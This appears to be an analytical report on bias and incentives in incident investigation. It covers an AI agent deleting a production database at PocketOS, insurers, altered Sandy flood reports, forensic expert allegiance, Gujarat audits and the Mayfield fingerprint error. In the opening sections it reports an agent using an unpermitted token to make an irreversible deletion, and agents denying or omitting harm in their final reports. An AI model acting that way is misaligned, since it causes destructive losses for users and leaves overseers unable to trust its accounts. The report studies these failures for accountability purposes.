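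Crane and Railway both had interests to protect. Crane had contacted lawyers and was asking other dissatisfied customers to come forward. Railway used its post to advertise its own agent tools, with which it promised an agent could not "go rogue". Even so, each account was specific enough for the other to contradict, and outsiders have less to go on in the Amazon case.

The unofficial accident report appears in *9 seconds*, an experiment in which mhsu2112 used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to write in the style of an air-crash investigation. It found an "agent-accelerated production-control failure" and spread responsibility more evenly than either company had. But the models worked only from public material, mainly the posts by Crane and Railway, so they could not correct for anything that both Crane and Railway had left out. One of the two models was also a later version of the one that had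 deleted the database.

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) grades the evidence in AI losses for insurance purposes. According to the paper, a better investigation would have required PocketOS to keep the prompts, the agent's plan, its tool calls, and the credential, infrastructure and backup records in a form that let an investigator match them up.

### The agent's confession

The most widely repeated evidence was the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the database, the agent quoted a rule against guessing and wrote "that's exactly what I did". It listed four ways it had broken its principles. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

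An employee's written confession is strong evidence partly because the employee has something to lose by making it, whereas an agent has nothing to lose. The agent also writes its answer after reading the transcript and an upset customer's question, so it can give a plausible account of its failure without any special knowledge of why it acted. Claude Opus 4.7 gave Anthropic's investigators contradictory answers about authorisation depending on how they phrased the question. Futurism warned at the time that Crane's account relied heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

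Some of the confession can be checked. If the saved system prompt contains the rules that the agent quoted, they were available to it when it acted. One of them forbids destructive *git* commands, which alter a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command, so it is doubtful that the agent broke the rule as written. The agent applied the rule more broadly to cover the deletion, which was ethically sensible.

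The agent's claim that it thought the volume belonged only to staging is harder to verify. If that is true, the deletion was a mistake rather than misalignment, although the agent still had no permission to use that token. Investigators could rerun the agent from just before the deletion with the volume clearly labelled as live. If the agent stopped, that would support its account. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

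Agents' reports can also understate harm. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. An investigator who accepts an agent's confession should therefore be willing to accept its denials, or explain why the two deserve different treatment.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the tendency to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish drew the idea from well-known accidents involving automation and the press coverage of them.

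Horizon fits this description closely. The subpostmasters had no control over the software and were the people nearest to the missing money. But the concept describes where blame tends to settle, which makes the process sound more passive than it was. The Post Office withheld evidence that would have helped the people it had convicted.

Amazon's case partly fits. "User error" most naturally refers to the engineer who let Kiro proceed, though it could also refer to the person who configured the role or the managers who allowed changes without a second approval. Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to the Financial Times, so the engineer was doing what the company wanted. But Amazon named nobody publicly, and it aimed its fixes at the process.

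At PocketOS, most of the blame fell on the agent rather than a person. Crane, the person closest to the incident, had an audience and told the story first, and Railway blamed "your AI" in the title of its own account. Some people online did accuse Crane of user error, but the agent was a better target for both companies because it could not dispute their accounts, one of which it had written. Blame may fall on whoever is least able to respond, which in an agent incident is sometimes the agent.

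User error is sometimes the right finding, depending on what the person could have known and done beforehand. A subpostmaster could not have found a bug in Fujitsu's code, but somebody at Amazon could have checked what the role allowed. PocketOS could reasonably say that Railway's process obscured what the token could do, but Railway stated in its documentation, which Crane quotes, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Relying on those backups was a user error, even if Railway should never have designed them that way.

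Vendors may also say that users should have given clearer instructions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* tested this on the incidents that the tested models had repeated most often. When the user's message restated the rule, harm still occurred in 67–80% of runs. A warning attached to the tool's output, naming the danger and its consequence, cut the rate to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it remained as high as 62% for another model. In those cases, the vendor or the host could have done more to prevent the harm than the user could by writing a better prompt.

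In the same project, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. Vendors could cite this as a better defence and blame their customers' systems. But if all five models tend to delete first and check later, comparing them with one another will not show how much that tendency contributes to the harm.

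## Investigators hired by insurers: flood claims and data breaches

After a loss, an insurer often pays for the investigation. The insurer usually had no part in building or configuring the software, so it has no work of its own to defend. But the amount it has to pay out depends on the cause.

As in the furniture retailer's case, the insurer owes nothing if its policy excludes the cause. An insurer that does pay a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue whoever was at fault, which lawyers call subrogation. If a policy covered the retailer's deleted records, the insurer would hope to find a defect in the vendor's product, because it could then recover the payout from the vendor.

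An insurer's interest in the findings also depends on the type of policy. Property insurance pays for the customer's own losses, so the insurer gains if the policy excludes the cause of the damage, and it may want the investigator to find such a cause. Liability insurance pays people whom the customer has harmed. The insurer and the customer both gain if nobody can prove that the customer was at fault, so the insurer may prefer that the investigation reach no conclusion.

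### A flood report rewritten

Hurricane Sandy flooded the coast of New York on 29 October 2012. Deborah Raimey and Larry Raisfeld owned a rental house about a block from the beach. After the storm, its floors had shifted, and the owners had to break down the back door to get in. Wright National Flood Insurance paid them about $60,000 for cosmetic damage. Whether it owed them more depended on what had damaged the structure.

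Wright had issued the policy under a federal programme. The New York State Attorney General's *Murky Waters* explains that the programme's standard policy paid for structural damage only if the force of the floodwater had directly caused it. The policy excluded damage from poor construction, gradual settling and "earth movement", even when a flood had made the earth move. So even when everyone agreed that a house had flooded, the payment depended on an engineer's opinion of what had caused the damage.

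*New York judge orders the disclosure of all drafts* reproduces the order by Gary Brown, a federal magistrate judge. According to the order, an engineering firm called U.S. Forensic then sent a licensed engineer, George Hernemar, to inspect the house. His report of 9 December concluded that the flood had damaged the structure and that the house was not worth repairing. The owners never received that report. Instead, they received one dated 7 January, also in Hernemar's name, which concluded that the flood had done no structural damage and that the soil had been shifting for years.

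Michael Garove, another engineer at the firm, had rewritten the report without visiting the house. He left Hernemar a note saying "we don't theorize about damages" and told him to finalise the new version, and Hernemar accepted every change. At a hearing in October 2014, Hernemar testified that he had rewritten the report himself after an open discussion. Wright's lawyer tried to end the hearing before Garove could speak, but Garove testified that they had not discussed it and conceded that he had written the January version.

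The owners discovered the change largely by luck. They called Wright several dozen times before it agreed to a second inspection, during which they saw the December report and photographed two of its pages.

Garove did have grounds for questioning the original report. Sand covered the foundation, and Hernemar had relied partly on the state of a neighbouring house to conclude that the foundation had collapsed. Brown accepted that this might have justified an inconclusive report. But Garove replaced one unsupported conclusion with another, writing that the inspection had found "no evidence" of damage to the foundation, although nobody could see it. A reviewer of an agent's transcript could make the same mistake by reporting no evidence of bad intent when the relevant part of the record is missing.

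It is still unclear how much damage the flood did. A city inspector estimated it at 63.4% of the building's value. When Hernemar returned after the sand was gone, he found a small amount of foundation damage, and Wright paid about $11,000 more. But a reviewer had changed the conclusion of his report on that visit too. The owners could no longer rent the house out or afford the mortgage, so they sold it for the value of the land. It has since been demolished.

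### From one house to a thousand claims

Brown called the firm's conduct "reprehensible gamesmanship". He barred Wright from using any expert in the case except Hernemar, and let the owners claim the cost of the hearing from Wright's lawyers. He also ordered the insurers in all of the more than 1,000 Sandy cases to hand over their engineers' drafts.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the flood programme, objected that Brown was blaming every engineering firm for what one had done. FEMA and the insurers filed more than 100 motions against the order. The committee of judges managing the cases in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected almost all of their arguments in *In re Hurricane Sandy Cases* (2014). It pointed out that it had required the disclosure of drafts since February. It did agree with some of the insurers that homeowners also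 had to disclose their own engineers' drafts.

By then, an inspecting engineer for a second firm, HiRise Engineering, had sworn that the firm copied his signature and seal onto a false report. International Business Times reported that when another Wright customer confronted an engineer about a report in his name, the engineer replied, "It's not the report I wrote." Homeowners' lawyers eventually said they had found more than 500 altered reports, according to ABA Journal's *Were Hurricane Sandy damage reports altered to reduce payments to homeowners?* The Attorney General's investigation led to the indictment of an engineering firm and its former manager for forgery and practising engineering without a licence.

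However, an altered report may still be accurate. Hernemar estimated that reviewers had made extensive changes to four or five of his roughly 50 reports. The New York State Attorney General found that many of the engineers were not structural specialists, and that their errors led to both overpayments and underpayments. The Attorney General thought most of the lawsuits arose because homeowners misunderstood or disagreed with what the policy covered.

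It isn't obvious why an insurer would have wanted the reports changed, since the federal government paid the claims and gave insurers slightly more for approving one than for denying it, according to United Policyholders' *Insurers accused of rigging Sandy flood claims with slanted reports*. But insurers had to repay any overpayment out of their own money, which gave them a reason to avoid generous payments. Steve Mostyn, whose firm represented Raimey and Raisfeld, told Insurance Journal (2015) that FEMA was deep in debt and had pressed insurers to limit payments. He also said that engineering firms altered reports to satisfy the insurers that hired them.

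An engineering firm that wants more work can guess what its client would like without such an instruction, and experiments have found that an expert's judgement can shift depending on who is paying. Garove may also have sincerely believed his version. He argued that an experienced reviewer could learn more from good photographs than a less experienced engineer could by visiting the house.

Peer review is normal in engineering, and United Policyholders notes that a published forensic engineering standard describes it. The problem at U.S. Forensic was that the report concealed the review, so readers could not tell that two engineers had disagreed or that the one who had seen the house had reached the opposite conclusion. The Attorney General recommended that insurers automatically send policyholders the final engineering report, and FEMA agreed to provide it on request. Neither measure would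 have helped Raimey and Raisfeld, who had received the final report but needed the draft.

### Data breaches without written reports

Cyber insurance can pay for investigating a break-in and for damages the victim owes to others. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, studied how insurers in the United States arrange these investigations. They interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people who worked in insurance, and collected 24 insurers' published lists of approved firms. They also presented 12 early findings at an online workshop, where practitioners persuaded them to drop one.

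A company that discovers a data breach calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm usually answers. The law firm recommends investigators from the insurer's panel, a list of approved firms that have agreed to prices in advance, typically at a discount of about 30%. Customers can use another firm if they arrange it when they buy the policy, but most follow the recommendation. Investigators want more work from the insurers and lawyers, so they avoid disputes with them. One law firm was on the panels of 80% of the insurers.

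The victim's lawyer often hires the investigator, mainly to keep the findings confidential. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. But attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer relies on, and work-product protection covers material prepared because a lawsuit is expected. A report for the victim's lawyer may therefore stay confidential when the same report for the victim's security department would not.

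These protections are uncertain, so many lawyers prefer not to have a report. "If I know there's likely to be litigation, we don't produce a report," one told Woods and colleagues. An investigator estimated that fewer than 5% of cases ended in a request for a formal report, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One case involved a long argument over whether a report could say that "the server was vulnerable". Most of the lawyers wanted investigators to give their recommendations orally or in slides, because a written list of what the victim should have done could help someone prove negligence.

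Most insurers accept that this is in their interest too. One of the largest cyber insurers in the country sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. A minority of underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price, complained that they could not learn which security measures worked.

Capital One, an American bank, tried to keep an investigator's report confidential after a data breach in 2019. It had kept the security company Mandiant on retainer since 2015, according to Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020). Hunton's *Forensic report deemed not privileged* adds that the two companies signed an ordinary work order for incident response in January 2019. After the breach, they signed a new agreement that included the bank's outside lawyers, and Capital One later claimed work-product protection for Mandiant's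 report.

In May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report without the litigation (Hogan Lovells, *Cyber investigations and privilege*). A district judge upheld the order on 25 June (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report*, 2020).

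The ruling gave the customers one report but probably discouraged many others. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling and fewer than 25% did afterward. Investigators noticed the same trend. Some lawyers also concluded that a breached organization should hire a new firm, even though its existing firm would already know the network, to make it clearer that the work was for litigation.

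In the Sandy cases, Brown had rejected a similar claim of work-product protection because the engineers wrote their drafts a year before anyone sued. His order was effective because the drafts existed, but a court can't make a company disclose a report that its lawyer told the investigators not to write.

It is hard to tell how much damage this secrecy does, because Woods and colleagues did not measure its effect on security and their interviewees had reasons to defend their own professions. Some interviewees saw no effect on the investigations. The panels also give small companies quick access to experienced investigators. Still, a company can't easily reconstruct an attack a year later if nobody wrote down how it happened.

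Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could request reports on minor incidents, which seldom lead to lawsuits. They also discuss a new legal protection for breach investigations, combined with a duty to record and share certain evidence. The protection would make it harder for breach victims to sue, so the duty to share would have to be strong enough to justify the protection.

Lawyers could handle agent incidents the same way. A transcript would probably not be protected from disclosure, since the software records it in the ordinary course of business. But if a developer's lawyers commissioned resampling experiments like the ones Anthropic published, they might be able to keep the results confidential. They could also advise the developer not to run such experiments.

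### Which insurers cover AI agents

Older insurance policies often did not mention AI, but insurers are starting to specify whether they cover losses from it. The law firm Fenwick reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the American industry, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. AIG and WR Berkley have asked regulators to approve broader exclusions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology*. Some of these bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

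With wording that broad, the insurer would want the investigator to find that AI was involved, and would no longer care whether the model, the access key or the engineer was mainly at fault. An insurer with this exclusion might have preferred press reports that an agent caused Amazon's outage to Amazon's own finding of user error.

Cyber policies are a poor fit for some agent incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that the deletion at PocketOS involved no attack or malware. Policies that cover technology companies' errors are more relevant, but Ropes & Gray warns that they may not pay either. Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were considering whether a rogue agent counts as a cyber criminal. If an insurer decided that a criminal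 has to know it is doing wrong, who gets paid could depend on whether the agent made a mistake or was misaligned.

A few insurers sell separate AI liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and the start-ups Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. Those limits would be ample for losses from a deleted database but small compared with the losses a widely used model could cause.

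No insurer appears to have said publicly who would investigate a claim involving an agent. The obvious candidates are the firms already on cyber insurers' panels. They know how to trace an intrusion, but they may never have rerun a model from a transcript. If the developer had withdrawn the model, they would need its help to do so. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in this market, expects deployers and developers to blame each other, so the firms would also be working in the middle of a dispute.

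### Insurers as overseers of AI developers

Some researchers think insurers should have a larger role. One is Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI. Weil's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), which the institute republished, criticises proposals for government-licensed private auditors to certify AI developers. Under most of these proposals, a developer would choose and pay its own auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, because companies issuing securities could shop around for a favourable rating.

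Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and lose customers to competitors if it overestimated it. The insurer could hire the same experts an auditor would, monitor the developer throughout the policy and insist on safety improvements. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment.

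Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* concedes that good risk models for the most advanced AI don't yet exist. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was any record of losses, and that they could charge opaque developers more. Weil accepts that this won't work for extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has little reason to care how large the loss might be. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of such risks and have insurers disclose their risk assessments. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also treats inability to pay as one of the conditions that determine whether insurance reduces harm.

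Weil's argument is strong before a loss but much weaker afterwards. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies that each pay $1 million if an AI agent causes a disaster. It estimates the risk at 1% a year and charges $10,000 per policy. If the risk is really 3%, it will lose an average of $2 million a year, so it has a strong reason to measure the risk accurately. But after a disaster, the insurer saves $1 million if its investigator finds that the policy excludes the cause.

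The insurer would still want to know the real cause to set next year's prices, but it could use that knowledge privately while arguing for a different cause in the claim dispute. Cyber insurers often did not even try to learn the cause. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Weil correctly cites cyber insurance as evidence that insurers can price a new risk, but it also shows that they can do so without investigating losses properly.

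Under the liability insurance that Weil proposes, the insurer would have little reason to expose the developer's mistakes after a loss. It would have to pay only if the developer was legally responsible, so the insurer that had assessed the developer strictly beforehand would now help defend it. In an Institute for Law & AI article, an AIUC employee asks whether AI insurers will reduce harm or merely shield their customers with "legal maneuvering".

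If the victim's insurer had paid for the retailer's lost records, it could sue the developer to recover the money, and it could afford the lawyers and experts needed to obtain the developer's evidence. Few victims could do this alone, as the subpostmasters found before they sued the Post Office together. The victim's insurer would be biased towards blaming the developer, and the developer's insurer against it, but a court could hear experts from both sides. If the insurers settled before trial, though, they could keep the evidence confidential, and other users of the same model might never learn what had gone wrong.

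## Two experiments on who pays the examiner

In a lawsuit between two insurers, each side would hire an expert, and each expert would probably favour their own client. This could happen even if the clients changed nobody's mind, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. Psychologists call the drift of an expert's opinion towards the hiring side adversarial allegiance. To separate this drift from the lawyers' choices, researchers have to assign experts to sides at random. One team did this with forensic psychologists in the United States. Another, in India, changed how a randomly chosen group of industrial plants got their pollution auditors.

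### Why real cases can't settle the question

Daniel Murrie, a forensic psychologist, first looked for allegiance to the hiring side in real trials. In 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, the prosecution's experts rated offenders as more psychopathic than the defence's experts did, by 1.03 standard deviations (summarised in Short, 2024, *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 85% of the defence experts.

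Some of that gap may have existed before anyone hired the experts. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death penalty cases. Most (140) would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would work for none. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, while nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the psychologists who would work for anyone.

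Incident investigators could sort themselves in the same way. If researchers who distrust a developer refuse its terms, those who accept them will tend to be more sympathetic to the developer, even if it never tries to influence them.

### The same offenders, scored for both sides

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided the selection problem by deceiving their experts. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in assessing sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to return a few weeks later to score offenders' files for pay. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people took the training and 108 returned.

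Each expert then spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. His remarks were only mildly slanted. For example, the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that he told the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. He also hinted at future paid work. In fact he had no client, and everyone scored the same three or four files from real past cases. Only four of the 108 experts guessed the truth.

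The experts used two standard tools. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items, such as lack of remorse, each scored from 0 to 2, and a total of 30 or more usually counts as high. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending mainly from recorded facts such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

In the three main cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. Short puts the significant differences at 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. The prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

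Scores on the Static-99R differed in the same direction, but by only 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, which Short describes as not statistically significant. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training* attributes the difference between the tools to how much judgement each requires. Two examiners are unlikely to disagree about an offender's age, but they may disagree about whether his remorse is sincere. An expert who decides three close calls in the client's favour moves the PCL-R total by three points, even though each rating looks reasonable.

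The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also doesn't isolate the effect of money, since both groups earned the same. The groups differed in which side they thought they were on, what the lawyer told them and who might hire them again. Paying investigators from a neutral source would remove the last of these influences, but they could still adopt a company's view of an incident by working with its staff.

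UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, a statement from Murrie's university, notes that not every expert showed bias. But the experts were poor judges of who did. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that many knew about allegiance in general but did not see their own vulnerability to it. According to Pacific Standard, public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An investigator's sincere assurance of impartiality is therefore weak evidence that the investigator is impartial.

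### Weaker results in later studies

Later experiments have produced the effect less reliably. Short describes one by McAuliff and Arter (2016), in which 25 experts read a police interview with a child. The share of comments favouring the prosecution was 0.84 standard deviations higher among the prosecution's experts. Despite its title, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports the researchers' conclusion that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. The experiment spread 25 people over four conditions, so either result could easily change in a larger study.

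Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, ran a larger experiment in Germany. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous allegation of child abuse for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the allegation. They did differ in the evidence they considered most important. The defence's experts put more weight on reasons to doubt the child than the experts for the victim's side did, a result that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that used the same letters from lawyers, only one of which produced allegiance.

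The German participants knew they were in a study and received a voucher worth a few euros, whereas Murrie's experts thought they were helping to decide whether real offenders would be locked up. This may explain the weaker effect. If allegiance does mainly affect the choice of evidence, it will be hard to spot in an incident report.

The results of attempts to correct the bias are discouraging. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants use a grid to score each piece of evidence against three rival explanations, but this made no significant difference. Short gave some participants a summary of an expert witness's duty to be impartial, which didn't help either, though with 38 people the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Researchers in model forensics rerun the model, which produces new evidence rather than only rearranging the examiner's existing judgements as a grid does.

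Experts can slant how they present even an objective score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators and found that they reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on the side they usually worked for. A survey can't show whether evaluators changed their practices after working for one side or got that work because of practices they already had.

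### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the plants most likely to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the system introduced in 1996, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. The board could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and in the year before the study it had disconnected almost 10% of plants for some time. An auditor who reported a serious violation could therefore do a client great harm, and the client could hire someone else next time.

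J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, describes the results in *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped tests. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports an experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a new system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it and left the rest in the old one.

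| | Old system | New system | What the change was meant to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment | Stop plants from shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Fee | Negotiated with the plant | A fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool | Stop plants from rewarding leniency, and cover the cost of a full audit |
| Checking | None | Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings | Make false readings risky |
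| Accuracy pay | None | Added in the second year | Make accurate readings profitable |

The repeat measurements also showed how inaccurate the old system was. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but 59% did. They reported readings just below the limit for nearly three-quarters of plants, when only 19% were in that range. Honest measurement errors would have scattered the readings on both sides of the limit.

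Under the old system, 29% of reports falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and auditors reported pollution levels 50–70% higher than under the old one. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

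The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which the board treated as a priority, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board. The board was already willing to act on better audits, so the trial can't show what accurate reports would achieve without such a regulator.

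### Which changes made the difference

The trial can show only the combined effect of random assignment, the pooled fee and the repeat measurements, because every plant in the new system got all three. The higher fee might have accounted for much of the improvement by paying for tests that auditors had been skipping. Repeat measurements might have kept auditors honest even if the plants had gone on paying them. Accuracy pay started a year later, but comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had also had time to learn that somebody was checking their work. Separating the effects would have required more groups of plants, each with a different combination of changes.

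Governments have still had to choose which parts to adopt. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random since 2015, and plants pay a fixed fee. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's 2025 national rules also require random selection and ban auditors with ties to the project. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The trial offers no evidence on whether random selection works if plants can still negotiate the price.

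Gujarat was also unusually ready for reform. 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, attributes this to the courts' involvement in pollution control, pressure from citizens and broad agreement, shared by industry and the auditors, that the old system was failing.

In the carbon market, project developers still hire the auditors who approve their carbon credits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects known to have greatly overstated their climate benefits. Of the approved auditors still active, 64% had validated at least one of these projects. Coglianese and Giles blame both financial incentives and unconscious bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). The 64% figure is consistent with the Gujarat results but much weaker evidence,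 because a firm that audits hundreds of projects may well approve a bad one no matter who pays it.

### Applying the results to agent incidents

Deciding what an agent knew when it deleted a database is more like scoring the PCL-R than the Static-99R, because the investigator has to infer something like a state of mind from ambiguous text. The allegiance experiments suggest that a company's influence will most affect whether the investigator calls the incident a mistake or misalignment, and will least affect the timeline or the list of permissions. Murrie's experts favored the side that hired them after 15 minutes with a lawyer, while an incident investigator may spend days or weeks among a company's staff. In court, an opposing expert may at least expose this bias, but most agent incidents get one outside investigation at best.

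Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a supply of interchangeable investigators. Few outside groups can analyse millions of tokens of transcripts and rerun a model, and some of those groups have worked closely with the developers or campaigned against them. Drawing at random from a list of three would still prevent a developer from choosing the friendliest investigator, which insurers' panels of approved firms don't do. But it wouldn't make the three equally competent or neutral, and a developer allowed to reject the investigator drawn could soon undo the benefit.

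Pooled payment would help most with commercial investigators, who depend on fees. METR already takes no payment from the companies it assesses, yet its investigators admitted that worries about future access had affected what they wrote about OpenAI. A pool would therefore also have to guarantee access for the assigned investigator. It also matters who runs the pool, because investigators might learn to be lenient to the whole industry if developers controlled the money, while a pool controlled by AI's critics could reward findings of misconduct.

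Repeat checks also deter less when investigations are rare. At Gujarat's rate of one in five, an auditor who invented ten readings would have about an 89% chance of having at least one checked, but an investigator who handled two incidents a year would have a 36% chance of being checked that year. Checking every investigation would make more sense for serious incidents.

A transcript is in one way easier to check than smoke, because it can be preserved. A second team can count the same commands or repeat the reruns and see whether it gets similar numbers. But no instrument measures whether the agent knew it was doing wrong. If a second reader agrees with the first, both may be right or they may share a bias. Paying investigators for accuracy would therefore suit the counts and the reruns, but paying them to agree about motives would encourage them to guess what the next reader will think.

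## The Mayfield fingerprint error and blind verification

In 2004, four experienced fingerprint examiners agreed that a print found in Madrid had come from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. They were all wrong, and Mayfield spent two weeks in custody. None of the four had an obvious reason to want him guilty. The case led the FBI to adopt blind verification, in which a second examiner studies the evidence without knowing the first one's conclusion.

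### From a bag in Madrid to an arrest in Oregon

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on it to the FBI. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* (2006), Terry Green, a supervisor at the FBI Laboratory, marked features on one of the prints and searched for similar prints in databases covering more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth. Police had taken his fingerprints when he was a teenager, over a charge that did not lead to a conviction. Green concluded that Mayfield had left the print and, following normal practice, did not examine the remaining candidates.

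Two colleagues agreed with Green. The FBI then watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing linking him to the bombings. One agent remarked that if he was guilty, he was "one cool customer". The FBI arrested him on 6 May because it feared that press leaks would make him flee.

On 19 May, Kenneth Moses, an expert appointed by the court, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

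### How the examiners made the print fit

Fingerprint examiners mainly compare the points where a ridge ends or splits. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* (2006) found that as many as ten such points on Daoud's finger closely resembled points on Mayfield's. This was extremely unusual, but a database search makes such coincidences more likely because the computer looks for the most similar prints. If the true source isn't on file, it returns the prints from innocent people that are most likely to confuse an examiner.

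Suppose the chance that a stranger's finger looks this similar is one in 100 million (an invented figure). A detective who checks one suspect's ten fingers has a one in ten million chance of being misled. A search of 470 million fingers should find about five misleading prints.

The resemblance then affected how Green read the rest of the print. He had marked seven points for the computer before he saw Mayfield's fingerprints. Afterwards he changed his reading of five of them, each time making the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Daoud's fingerprint later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of those five.

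Green also found five points that did not exist on Daoud's finger, which brought his total to 15. He and his unit chief, Michael Wieners, also relied on tiny details such as pores, none of which matched Daoud's finger. The whole upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's. Green decided it came from a separate touch, perhaps by someone else, although the ridges ran continuously across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides.

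The Inspector General called this circular reasoning, because the examiners used Mayfield's print to decide what they were seeing in the one from Madrid. Investigators could show this only because the computer search had preserved Green's first reading and the true source was later found. The laboratory did not require examiners to record what they saw in a print before looking at a suspect's. Sequential unmasking is based on controlling the order in which examiners receive information.

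### What the other examiners already knew

Every examiner who checked Green's work knew that someone had already declared a match.

| Examiner | What the examiner already knew | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, who formally verified the match | Green had identified Mayfield | Match |
| Michael Wieners, who reviewed the result | Green and Massey had identified Mayfield | Match |
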